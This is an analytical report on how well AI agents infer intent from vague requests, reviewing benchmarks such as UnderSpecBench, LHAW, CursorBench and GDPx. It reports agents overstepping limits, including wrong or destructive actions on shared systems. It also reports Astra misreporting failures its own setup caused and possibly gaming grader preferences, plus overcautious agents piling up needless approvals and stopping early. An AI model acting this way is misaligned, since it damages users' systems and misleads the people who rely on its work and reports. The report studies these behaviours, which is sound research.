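Many tasks offer optional steps, such as tidying a neighbouring function. A model has to decide how sure it must be that the user wants a step before taking it. If a wanted step is worth *G* to the user and an unwanted one costs *L*, the step is worth taking when the probability *p* that the user wants it satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 50% when an unwanted step does as much harm (*L*) as a wanted one does good (*G*). It rises to 90% when the harm is nine times the good, as it might be when deleting a file.

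Training can lower a model's threshold for taking optional steps without improving its judgement about which ones users want. In a hypothetical example, a user wants 50 of 100 optional steps.

| Model | Wanted steps left out | Unwanted steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 5 |
| After training to do more | 10 | 20 |
| After training to judge better | 10 | 5 |

Someone who complained only about unfinished work would see the same improvement in both trained models. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completing tasks encourages them to act when they should hold back. Penalising every unrequested step could make a model too reluctant to act.

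Anthropic's advice to users suggests that something like this has happened. It includes an instruction for Fable 5 not to refactor, or restructure, code beyond what the task requires, with the example that a bug fix "doesn't need surrounding cleanup." In *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It* (2026), the developer Pawel Jozefiak describes setting the model to maximum reasoning effort on the first day of using it, and reports that it turned a two-line fix into a refactor and rewrote files it had not been asked to touch.

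A few months later, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists nearly the opposite symptoms, such as a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it, or that reports nearby problems without fixing them. Perhaps Anthropic overcorrected in training, although the guides don't explain the change. A user who kept the old instruction against cleanup might now make the new model's habit worse. Anthropic's general guide shows a similar shift in two other model lines. It flags literal instruction following for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and task scope for the later Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5. (Scope can mean doing too little as well as too much, so this pattern is only suggestive.)

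### Vague instructions in operations work

Ji and colleagues measured how often agents exceed the limits of a vague request in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a project), rolling back a release and silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

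For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and derived 31 others by swapping parts of the wording. They varied three things:

- **Intended action:** four levels, from a clear statement of what to do to one with little context and signs that the system is live.
- **Target:** four levels, from the full name of a single object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
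- **Consequences:** two levels. The action affects either a contained development system or a shared one, where a mistake would reach other people and be hard to undo.

This makes 32 versions per family and 2,208 prompts in total. All versions in a family have the same files, tools and correct action. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without asking for confirmation.

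After each run, a program compared the system's state before and after. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed any object other than the intended one, and excessive scope if the agent did something broader or more destructive than necessary, even to the right object. Either counts as crossing a boundary. A run is a safe success only if the agent performs the intended action without crossing a boundary, so force-deleting a protected branch doesn't count, even though the branch is gone.

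| Model and framework | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Share of actions that crossed | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
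| DeepSeek V4, OpenCode | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Every agent crossed a boundary more often than it succeeded safely. The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8–67.8%, but that counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0–46.3%.

A vague target caused the most damage. The next table combines the five agents' results and compares the clearest wording with the vaguest, and contained consequences with shared ones.

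| What changed | Agent acted | Actions that were safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| Target became vaguer | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intended action became vaguer | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Consequences became more serious | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

When several objects fitted the description, agents usually picked a plausible one and acted on it. They could often handle a vaguely worded action if the target was clear. Naming the exact branch or database is probably the easiest way for users to prevent mistakes.

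The last row is the most worrying. An agent should need more confidence before acting on a shared system, but each of the five agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher. The only change to the task was in its wording, which may have been too subtle for them to notice.

The type of work mattered more than the choice of agent. Excessive scope occurred in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar tasks, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. In both of these higher-rate categories, changing a single setting can affect a whole system. The five agents' overall rates ranged only from 24.9% to 44.4%.

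These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use. Many companies require a person to approve risky commands, and a human operator would know things about the company that the containers didn't include. Some prompts also gave the agent no way to identify the target, so asking was the best response. The benchmark records questions but doesn't count them as successes, and nobody answers them, so an agent that asks can't finish the task.

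### Whether more capable models overreach less

Ji and colleagues' results don't show that more capable models cross boundaries less often. DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes but also the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It crossed boundaries more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, although both versions of DeepSeek V4 solved more coding tasks than Haiku in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

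DeepSeek may still have been better than Haiku at choosing the target when prompts were vague, but it guessed far too often. In OpenCode, Haiku acted on 63.7% of prompts with the clearest targets but only 38.6% of those with the vaguest, while DeepSeek acted on more than 80% of both. DeepSeek's actions therefore included more of the hard cases, yet the share that crossed a boundary was about the same as Haiku's. A success rate alone would not show this difference between judgement and threshold, which also appeared in the earlier example.

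None of the three models was near the frontier in July 2026, so the study can't settle the question for the strongest models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Unlike Sol, Astra also never overreached in OpenAI's hacking test. But OpenAI changed its alignment training between the two models, so these improvements may not come from greater general ability.

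### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026 and roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This makes it a useful test of whether intelligence and reading intent go together. If a single ability governs both, Astra should also be among the best models at understanding what users mean.

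In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra 6.2 can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty with the question "what did the user want me to do." Most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative, and users often complained that the model expanded the task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new models very smart but acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make them "nice to work with."

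Researchers at SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers AI and chips, reached a similar view even though the model ranked first on their own benchmark, GDPx. The benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report an overall score of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, but call OpenAI's latest models "extremely unpleasant to work with." They blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for the model to imitate, though this is a guess from outside OpenAI.

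The strongest evidence in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from GDPx's alignment tasks, where it scored 37.6%, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A hospital or insurer might care more about such behaviour than about whether the model is pleasant.

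The gap is large, but it may rest on few tasks. If GDPx's tasks were spread evenly over its 11 fields, only about 19 would concern alignment. Kan and colleagues also warn that safety filters sometimes block models on these tasks, which lowers the scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so some of Fable's failures could be refusals rather than careless actions. A comparison that left out blocked runs would be more informative.

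The complaints are imperfect evidence too, because people who post about a new model aren't a random sample of its users, and few of them give two models the same request. Kan and colleagues also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering, so a developer could mistake poor coding for a failure to understand the request.

Recent accusations that Claude sabotages machine-learning projects show how hard it is to interpret user reports. Breunig had seen screenshots and hearsay but no full logs or repeatable experiments. An unexpected choice by a proactive model can look like sabotage, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5.2's abilities in some areas of AI development. Asking the model why it did something doesn't help much, because it will usually apologise to an angry user even when its choice was good.

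Still, the criticism of GPT-6.2 Astra probably reflects a real problem, because it comes from several sources, including the model's developer and a firm that ranks the model first. The test and the complaints also concern different errors. Asking permission and protecting personal data reduce overreach, while users mostly complain that the model misreads the goal or does more than they wanted. A model could check before sending a patient's records anywhere and still misunderstand what kind of summary the doctor asked for.

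Mowshowitz suspects that the model aims for whatever an AI grader would rate highly. That would explain both results, since a grader might reward extra work on a coding task and requests for permission on an insurance task. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a developer could raise scores in both areas without making the model better at understanding its users.

GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore good evidence that a model can top a general index without being equally good at inferring what users want. This counts against the idea that the leading models lead because they understand vague requests better. However, one exception doesn't rule out a general link between the two, and nobody in these accounts gave the model both fully specified and vague versions of the same tasks.

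Popularity among users doesn't track benchmark scores closely either. Some users called Google's Gemini 4 Neon the best model in the world in November, although it scored only 10.1% on GDPx. Kan and colleagues think most online commentators don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference between models, and so judge them by how pleasant they are to use. That would support the weaker claim that a model's reputation in everyday work depends more on how pleasant it is to use than on its ability. However, pleasantness includes tone and speed as well as skill with vague requests.

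### What developers tell users to correct

If frontier models could reliably infer what users want, their developers would have little reason to publish detailed advice on prompting them. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 covers several habits that users may need to correct:

- **Early stopping:** On long tasks, the model sometimes ends its turn with a list of what remains, an offer to continue, or a halt at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Anthropic suggests telling it not to stop while it still owes the user work.
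- **Approvals:** The guide has a section for people who approve an agent's steps as it works, or whose standing instructions contain rules about approval.
- **Accumulated caution:** Agents may ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Anthropic advises users to keep caution "from piling up", and some of the guide's remedies involve deleting lines from standing instructions or from the notes and rules that agents carry.

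Early stopping is more common at low and medium reasoning effort, and Anthropic recommends medium for chat, interactive coding and everyday knowledge work. People who send casual requests may therefore be among the most likely to see it. Early stopping also seems inconsistent with the product page's description of a model that works on ambiguous problems for days, although a model can do that in some runs and stop too soon in others.

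An instruction against one of these habits can encourage another error. An agent told to keep going might continue when the user wanted to be asked first, while requiring approval for every command would bring back the interruptions. A more useful instruction would specify which steps the agent may take freely and which need permission. For the crash on empty input, the user might allow any change to the loading code but none to the data files.

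A careful prompt can be short. Anthropic says that a short instruction can control most of Fable 5's behaviours, so users don't have to list each one by name. But Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* adds that established prompting practices still matter and that the model performs even better with them. In Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, a developer calls Fable the first model whose work is limited mainly by the developer's own ability to clarify what it doesn't know. As models get better at carrying out tasks, a larger share of the problems may come from what users leave out.

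These guides are good evidence that frontier models still need some careful prompting, but they don't show how much a vague prompt lowers performance or whether it would lower a weaker model's performance more. Much of the advice is also for developers, who can build the corrections into their products so that users don't have to add them.

Users may also disagree about how much prompting a model needs because they want different things. Breunig points out that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI help shape what their models do by default, so short prompts work well for those engineers. Anyone who wants something else has to specify it. Simple prompts had often been enough for Breunig's web projects, but the experiments needed written rules, such as a rule to change one variable at a time. Those rules largely stopped the silent changes, which Breunig had also seen in GPT and GLM models.

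## How models do on real work and with real users

One version of the claim is that benchmark gains don't carry over to real use, so a new model can score higher without becoming more useful to the people who rely on it. Researchers can test this by giving models work that somebody needed done, or by having members of the public use them.

### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the best available agents some tasks from Ho's regular work. The agents failed all of them. Epoch AI has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, in which it holds models to the same standards as its staff.

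*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October results, in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

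Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The leading models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch AI's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

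The average leaves out one clear success. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, and Epoch AI now partly automates the work. Dropping tasks that a model can do keeps the average low, so the 65% somewhat understates what the models can take over.

The two leaders were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166. For scale, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored nine points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out about a month earlier. The measure on which the leaders tied had only 11 tasks, so the tie doesn't contradict the three-point gap on the index.

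Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in November Fable 5.2 raised the record on the index to 174. Hong (2026) then tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The first two lead the index, but none of the six met the employee standard. Leading the index was therefore not enough to do Epoch AI's work unsupervised, although the standard is so high that a model could improve a great deal and still miss it.

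### Why benchmark gains can go unnoticed

All-or-nothing scoring magnified the differences between models on HiL-Bench, and the same effect can keep users from noticing a model's progress. Suppose a piece of work is usable only if it meets ten independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65% of the time produces usable work about 1% of the time. At 80% the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The second 15-point gain therefore adds about five times as much usable work as the first.

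A model that misunderstands a real task will miss several requirements at once, so the requirements aren't independent. Still, results on the knowledge-work test AA-Briefcase show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model at the time, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Users who need finished work might reasonably see no progress for several releases and then a large improvement in one.

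This may be happening with the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

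Some of the improvement comes from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety upgraded for the newer tests, but a client who pays for finished work benefits either way. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress exists only on benchmarks, at least for the kinds of projects in the index. They don't show that the models got better at handling vague requests, because the same gains could have come from doing well-described work better.

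Individual benchmarks can still give a misleading picture of progress. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data, extended it with unpublished tasks.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
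| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out ones. The other four are within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks but spread over 5.1 points on the held-out ones. A buyer who had seen only the public scores would find Fable 5 surprisingly good in practice and might attribute this to its grasp of what people mean. The other models' familiarity with the public tasks, or with similar ones, could produce the same surprise even if all five handled vague requests equally well. Mercor's held-out tasks may also differ from the public ones in ways that suit Fable 5, so the table doesn't establish that the other developers trained on the public tasks.

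### Why Epoch AI's tasks can't isolate vagueness

The gap between defined and open-ended tasks in the Automation Reports may not be due only to models struggling when people don't spell out what they want. The open-ended tasks leave out information, but they are also often harder, and they require judgement that a longer prompt might not supply.

Astra's pilot experiment involved all three. Astra missed an implicit requirement when it set the limit, because a researcher should know to give models enough room to answer. A sentence in the prompt might have prevented that mistake. But Astra also showed poor scientific judgement by not suspecting the setup once 22% of the runs had failed, as a careful researcher would have. Missing information is an even less convincing explanation for the cluttered graphic, because Fable 5.1 had examples of what Epoch AI wanted.

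The defined tasks also differ in subject, and include coding and data analysis, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models intensively. A model might do well on them for that reason rather than because of how completely Epoch AI described the work. The models also couldn't ask a manager what the graphic was for, as a new employee probably would. Giving the same models the same 11 tasks with fuller instructions would show how much of the missing 35% comes from gaps in the original instructions.

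### Members of the public with medical questions

People outside software often don't know which details a model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of people asking models about their health. The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. It is still useful because it tested each model on the same cases, first alone and then with real people.

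Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each case. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of the three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

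| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

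Participants using any of the three models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at identifying the condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The table shows roughly how much of this came from what people left out. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell about 26 points, from 95% to 69%, when participants described the case in their own words. Missing information has its direct effect at this step. The share fell at least another 34 points, to less than 35%, between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

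Missing information doesn't explain all of the first loss either. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the participant never did. Nine in 30 is consistent with the 26-point loss, though a sample this small could easily be off by 15 points. The models also made mistakes. One put too much weight on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

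The second loss comes more from how people use the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Missing information may contribute indirectly, because a model given only half the symptoms may list more possibilities. But Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so missing information can't be the only reason people using a model do worse than the model by itself.

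A stronger model made little difference to what people decided to do. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right action 15.9 points more often than Llama 3. When participants used the models, the reported test statistics imply that each of the three groups scored within about two points of the control group, so little of that lead can have remained. This goes against the idea that a stronger model's lead grows with real users, although people who ignore a model's advice will do about equally well with any model. Command R+ was the worst of the models at naming medical conditions on its own and the best in conversation with participants, but the margins of error in conversation overlap.

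Medical benchmarks didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions on the same conditions and found that the models' scores had little relation to how participants did. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. This shows that benchmarks fail to predict which cases go wrong, but the researchers say it is unclear whether a newer model with higher scores would help people more than GPT-4o did. Current models might ask for the missing symptoms more often and explain more clearly which suggestion to take seriously.

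The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that had read the scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both far more often than the human participants. How often they named a relevant condition in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. HiL-Bench, Dialogue-SWEBench and SWE-Interact, which test coding agents in conversation, also depend on simulated users and may be too optimistic in the same way.

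However, coding agents avoid part of the problem. A chatbot that names the right condition still depends on the user to act on it, while an agent that finds the right fix can make the change itself. We should therefore expect the larger of the two losses in the medical trial, from users not acting on correct answers, to be smaller for agents. The loss from what people fail to mention could be just as large for agents as it was in the trial.

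### CursorBench

Cursor sells a code editor that gives developers access to models from several labs. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, reports that a team there noticed public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. The team built its own test, CursorBench, from the messy requests engineers actually make. One task consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the code, and the model has to notice the mistake.

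The tasks come from Cursor Blame, which traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) attributes the requests to Cursor's own engineers. As with SWE-chat, requests too vague to produce usable code are probably missing. Cognition takes a similar approach in its coding benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The prompts are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer what the project's maintainer intended.

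CursorBench can rank a model much lower than a public benchmark suggests. BestHub's *Cursor’s Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 1.5, scored 74.8 on SWE-bench but 44.2 on CursorBench, where GPT-5.4 scored about 63. Vague requests could explain Composer's lower CursorBench score, but so could larger tasks or unfamiliar code, since CursorBench's tasks, unlike SWE-bench's projects, aren't public.

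CursorBench has ranked models much as a broad index does. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166. On Cursor's version 4.0, Opus 5.5 led with 57.8%, followed by Argon with 52.9% and Fable 5.1 with 51.8%. On version 4.1, Fable 5.2, which scores highest of these models on the index, also beats Opus 5.5 and Argon. Four models are too few to settle anything, but someone who knew only their index scores could have predicted their order on Cursor's messier tasks.

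Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, leads version 4.1 of CursorBench. Some users called it the best model in the world, although it did poorly on GDPx. Cursor designed CursorBench to match users' judgments, and in this case it matches theirs. But GDPx mostly covers fields other than coding, so Neon may simply be better at coding than at other work.

A model's ranking depends heavily on its effort setting. The table shows Cursor's scores for five models at the four effort settings they share.

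| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Average cost per task, low → extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% | 57.7% | 63.7% | 65.4% | $1.26 → $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 23.9% | 46.4% | 57.3% | 61.4% | $0.28 → $8.09 |
| Fable 5.2 | 53.4% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 58.8% | $4.26 → $17.84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 56.7% | $1.43 → $6.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% | 28.7% | 33.2% | 37.4% | $0.98 → $4.32 |

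Fable 5.2 leads Neon by 7.9 points at low effort but trails it by 6.6 at extra high effort. Someone who uses the lowest settings could therefore find that Fable handles careless requests best, while someone who uses the highest would prefer Neon. The settings also aren't equivalent across companies. Neon at medium effort costs less than Fable at low effort and scores 4.3 points higher.

The effort setting can also hide progress between releases. Grok 4.7 scores 4.3 points higher than Grok 4.6 at extra high effort but 1.6 points lower at low effort. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, so the low-effort drop is best read as no change. A user on the low setting would then see no improvement from an upgrade that raised the model's best score, however clear or vague their requests were.

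CursorBench is poorly suited to tracking long-term progress because Cursor keeps changing it. Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on an earlier version, but its successor scored 51.8% on version 4.0, which introduced harder, longer tasks. Version 4.1 was a smaller revision that changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time, but it still reordered some models. Gemini 4 Argon went from 2.6 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 2.1 points ahead at their best listed settings. A lead of two or three points on this test therefore depends partly on which tasks Cursor included.

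Cursor's benchmark also doesn't isolate how models handle vague requests. Version 4.0 added tasks on understanding intent, but the ranking combines them with refactoring, investigation and other categories into a single score. The benchmark also doesn't include a second version of each task with a complete description, so a higher score may just mean that a model is better at finding bugs.

Keeping CursorBench's tasks private protects them from memorisation, but outsiders can't check whether the grading accepts other reasonable readings of a vague request. Epoch AI tracks CursorBench but takes the results from Cursor's own ranking instead of running the test itself. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Cursor relied on version 3.1 scores to present its own Composer 2.5 as a leader in quality for the price. Cursor could train its models on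 the kinds of requests it uses in the test, which would make them better for its customers but also give them an advantage over rivals in the ranking.

There is less reason to suspect favouritism in the current ranking because it includes no Composer models. It also includes no GPT-6 models, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's reported trouble understanding users' intent would lower its score on requests like these.

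## How to measure success under imperfect instructions

A test built from short, real requests, such as Cursor's, still needs a rule for what counts as success. In the earlier example of the crash on empty input, half of the users wanted an empty table and the rest wanted an error or a warning. If the test accepts only the empty table, a model that always returns one will always pass, while a model that always logs a warning will always fail. This happens even though the warning had the highest expected value and neither model gathered any information about the user.

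A test with one accepted result can still be fair over many tasks, as long as the accepted results vary as much as users' wishes do. A model's score is then its chance of giving a user what they wanted. But even a perfect guesser would pass this task only half the time, so a low score on vague requests may not mean the model did badly. In most coding benchmarks, the accepted result also comes from the project's developers, who may have wanted something different from the person making the request.

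People who use an agent often disagree with automated checks of whether it succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed errors, such as a change to the wrong order, and auditors have found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks. Still, with disagreement this large, the score is a poor measure of whether customers felt they got what they wanted.

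### Grading when several results are acceptable

The simplest remedy is to accept any reasonable result, but this makes sense only where the project's files leave the choice open. For the crash, the tests could check only that the program no longer crashes and that files with data still load. But if the project's other loading functions all raise errors, a careful agent would do the same, and it would score no higher on these tests than an agent that hadn't checked those functions.

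A rubric can cover requirements that automatic tests miss, such as whether the agent told the user what it had changed. It should list only requirements the user would insist on, and each should be one that the agent could have discovered or that almost any user would want. AM-Bench broke this rule by grading agents on constraints missing from their prompts. A good rubric also makes graders more consistent. Malaviya and colleagues gave people a checklist of the user's wishes before they compared two chatbot answers. On average, 71–76% of the judgements matched the majority's choice, rising to 77–83% when one answer met more of the checklist than the other.

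Letting the model ask clarifying questions leaves the choice to the user, who knows the answer. But the test then also measures how willing the model is to ask, and someone has to reply. A model that can work out the answer from the files shouldn't score lower than one that simply asks, so the test needs a second condition in which the model can't ask questions.

An agent that can't ask could still report its assumption, for example by writing that it returned an empty table and can raise an error instead. If having to correct a wrong guess subtracts 0.2 from a success score of 1, as in the earlier example, a clearly reported wrong guess could score 0.8. The agent should get this score only if the mistake is easy to undo and the code does what the agent reports, since Tamkin and colleagues found that models often couldn't name the feature they had used. Graders would also have to penalise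 long lists of assumptions, because a model could otherwise report thirty and leave the user to find the one that matters.

### How LHAW tests whether a missing detail matters

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, avoid much of this problem by concentrating on details that an agent needs in order to succeed. They leave out requests with several valid readings. Their method turns complete prompts from existing benchmarks into underspecified ones in three steps:

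1. A language model marks the pieces of a prompt that it could remove. It sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context. It then rates how badly the task would go with the wrong value (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The model removes or blurs one or more pieces. In a task that asks for sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet, it can delete the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color."
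3. Agents attempt the new prompt several times, and the researchers compare which parts of the task each attempt completed.

The ratings from the first step give each piece a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 because the task fails without it and an agent can't guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

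The third step matters most, because it replaces the model's opinion about which details are important with evidence.

| What happens in the repeated attempts | Label |
|---|---|
| None succeeds | Outcome-critical |
| Some succeed, and the results vary | Divergent |
| All succeed | Benign |
| All fail in the same way, having done what the shorter prompt asks | New task |

Pu and colleagues discard prompts that become different tasks when details are removed. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent that lists all users has followed the prompt correctly. The same filter would probably have removed the AM-Bench prompt that asked for "a suitable summary" of a file when the only accepted answer was its line count.

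Pu and colleagues deleted details from office tasks to produce 233 prompts, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Vague wording did more harm than deletion. Agents solved 29.6% of prompts at least once when the detail was deleted, but only 19.2% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents can notice an obviously missing detail but tend to make a confident wrong assumption about a vague phrase. Real users often write such phrases, so tests that only delete text may make gaps too easy to notice.

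The finished benchmark has 285 prompts, all made by deletion. The table shows results for the 100 prompts from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use outside tools and data. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Full prompt | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, may ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
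| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |

Asking for the missing details recovered about half of the loss for most models in this study, although it added only four to seven points on the office tasks. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once with the full prompt, so those three models were certain to score 100% with it, while the other two were not. This selection accounts for some of Opus 4.5's 13-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 with the full prompt, and for some of the apparent loss when details were missing. The lead's fall to 8 points without those details is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that leads grow when requests are vague.

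Selection causes a bigger problem on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical prompts and all of the others, which is what we would expect if the researchers had used its own attempts to label the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical prompts without asking. If the labels did come from GPT-5.2's attempts, its overall score of 69% is just the share of easier prompts the researchers chose to include. Its rise to 91% when it could ask may also be partly luck. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three times in a row 34% of the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt whether or not it asks.

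How often a model asks questions also depends on its instructions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Comparing how often models ask is meaningful only if they all receive the same instruction.

### Requests taken from production

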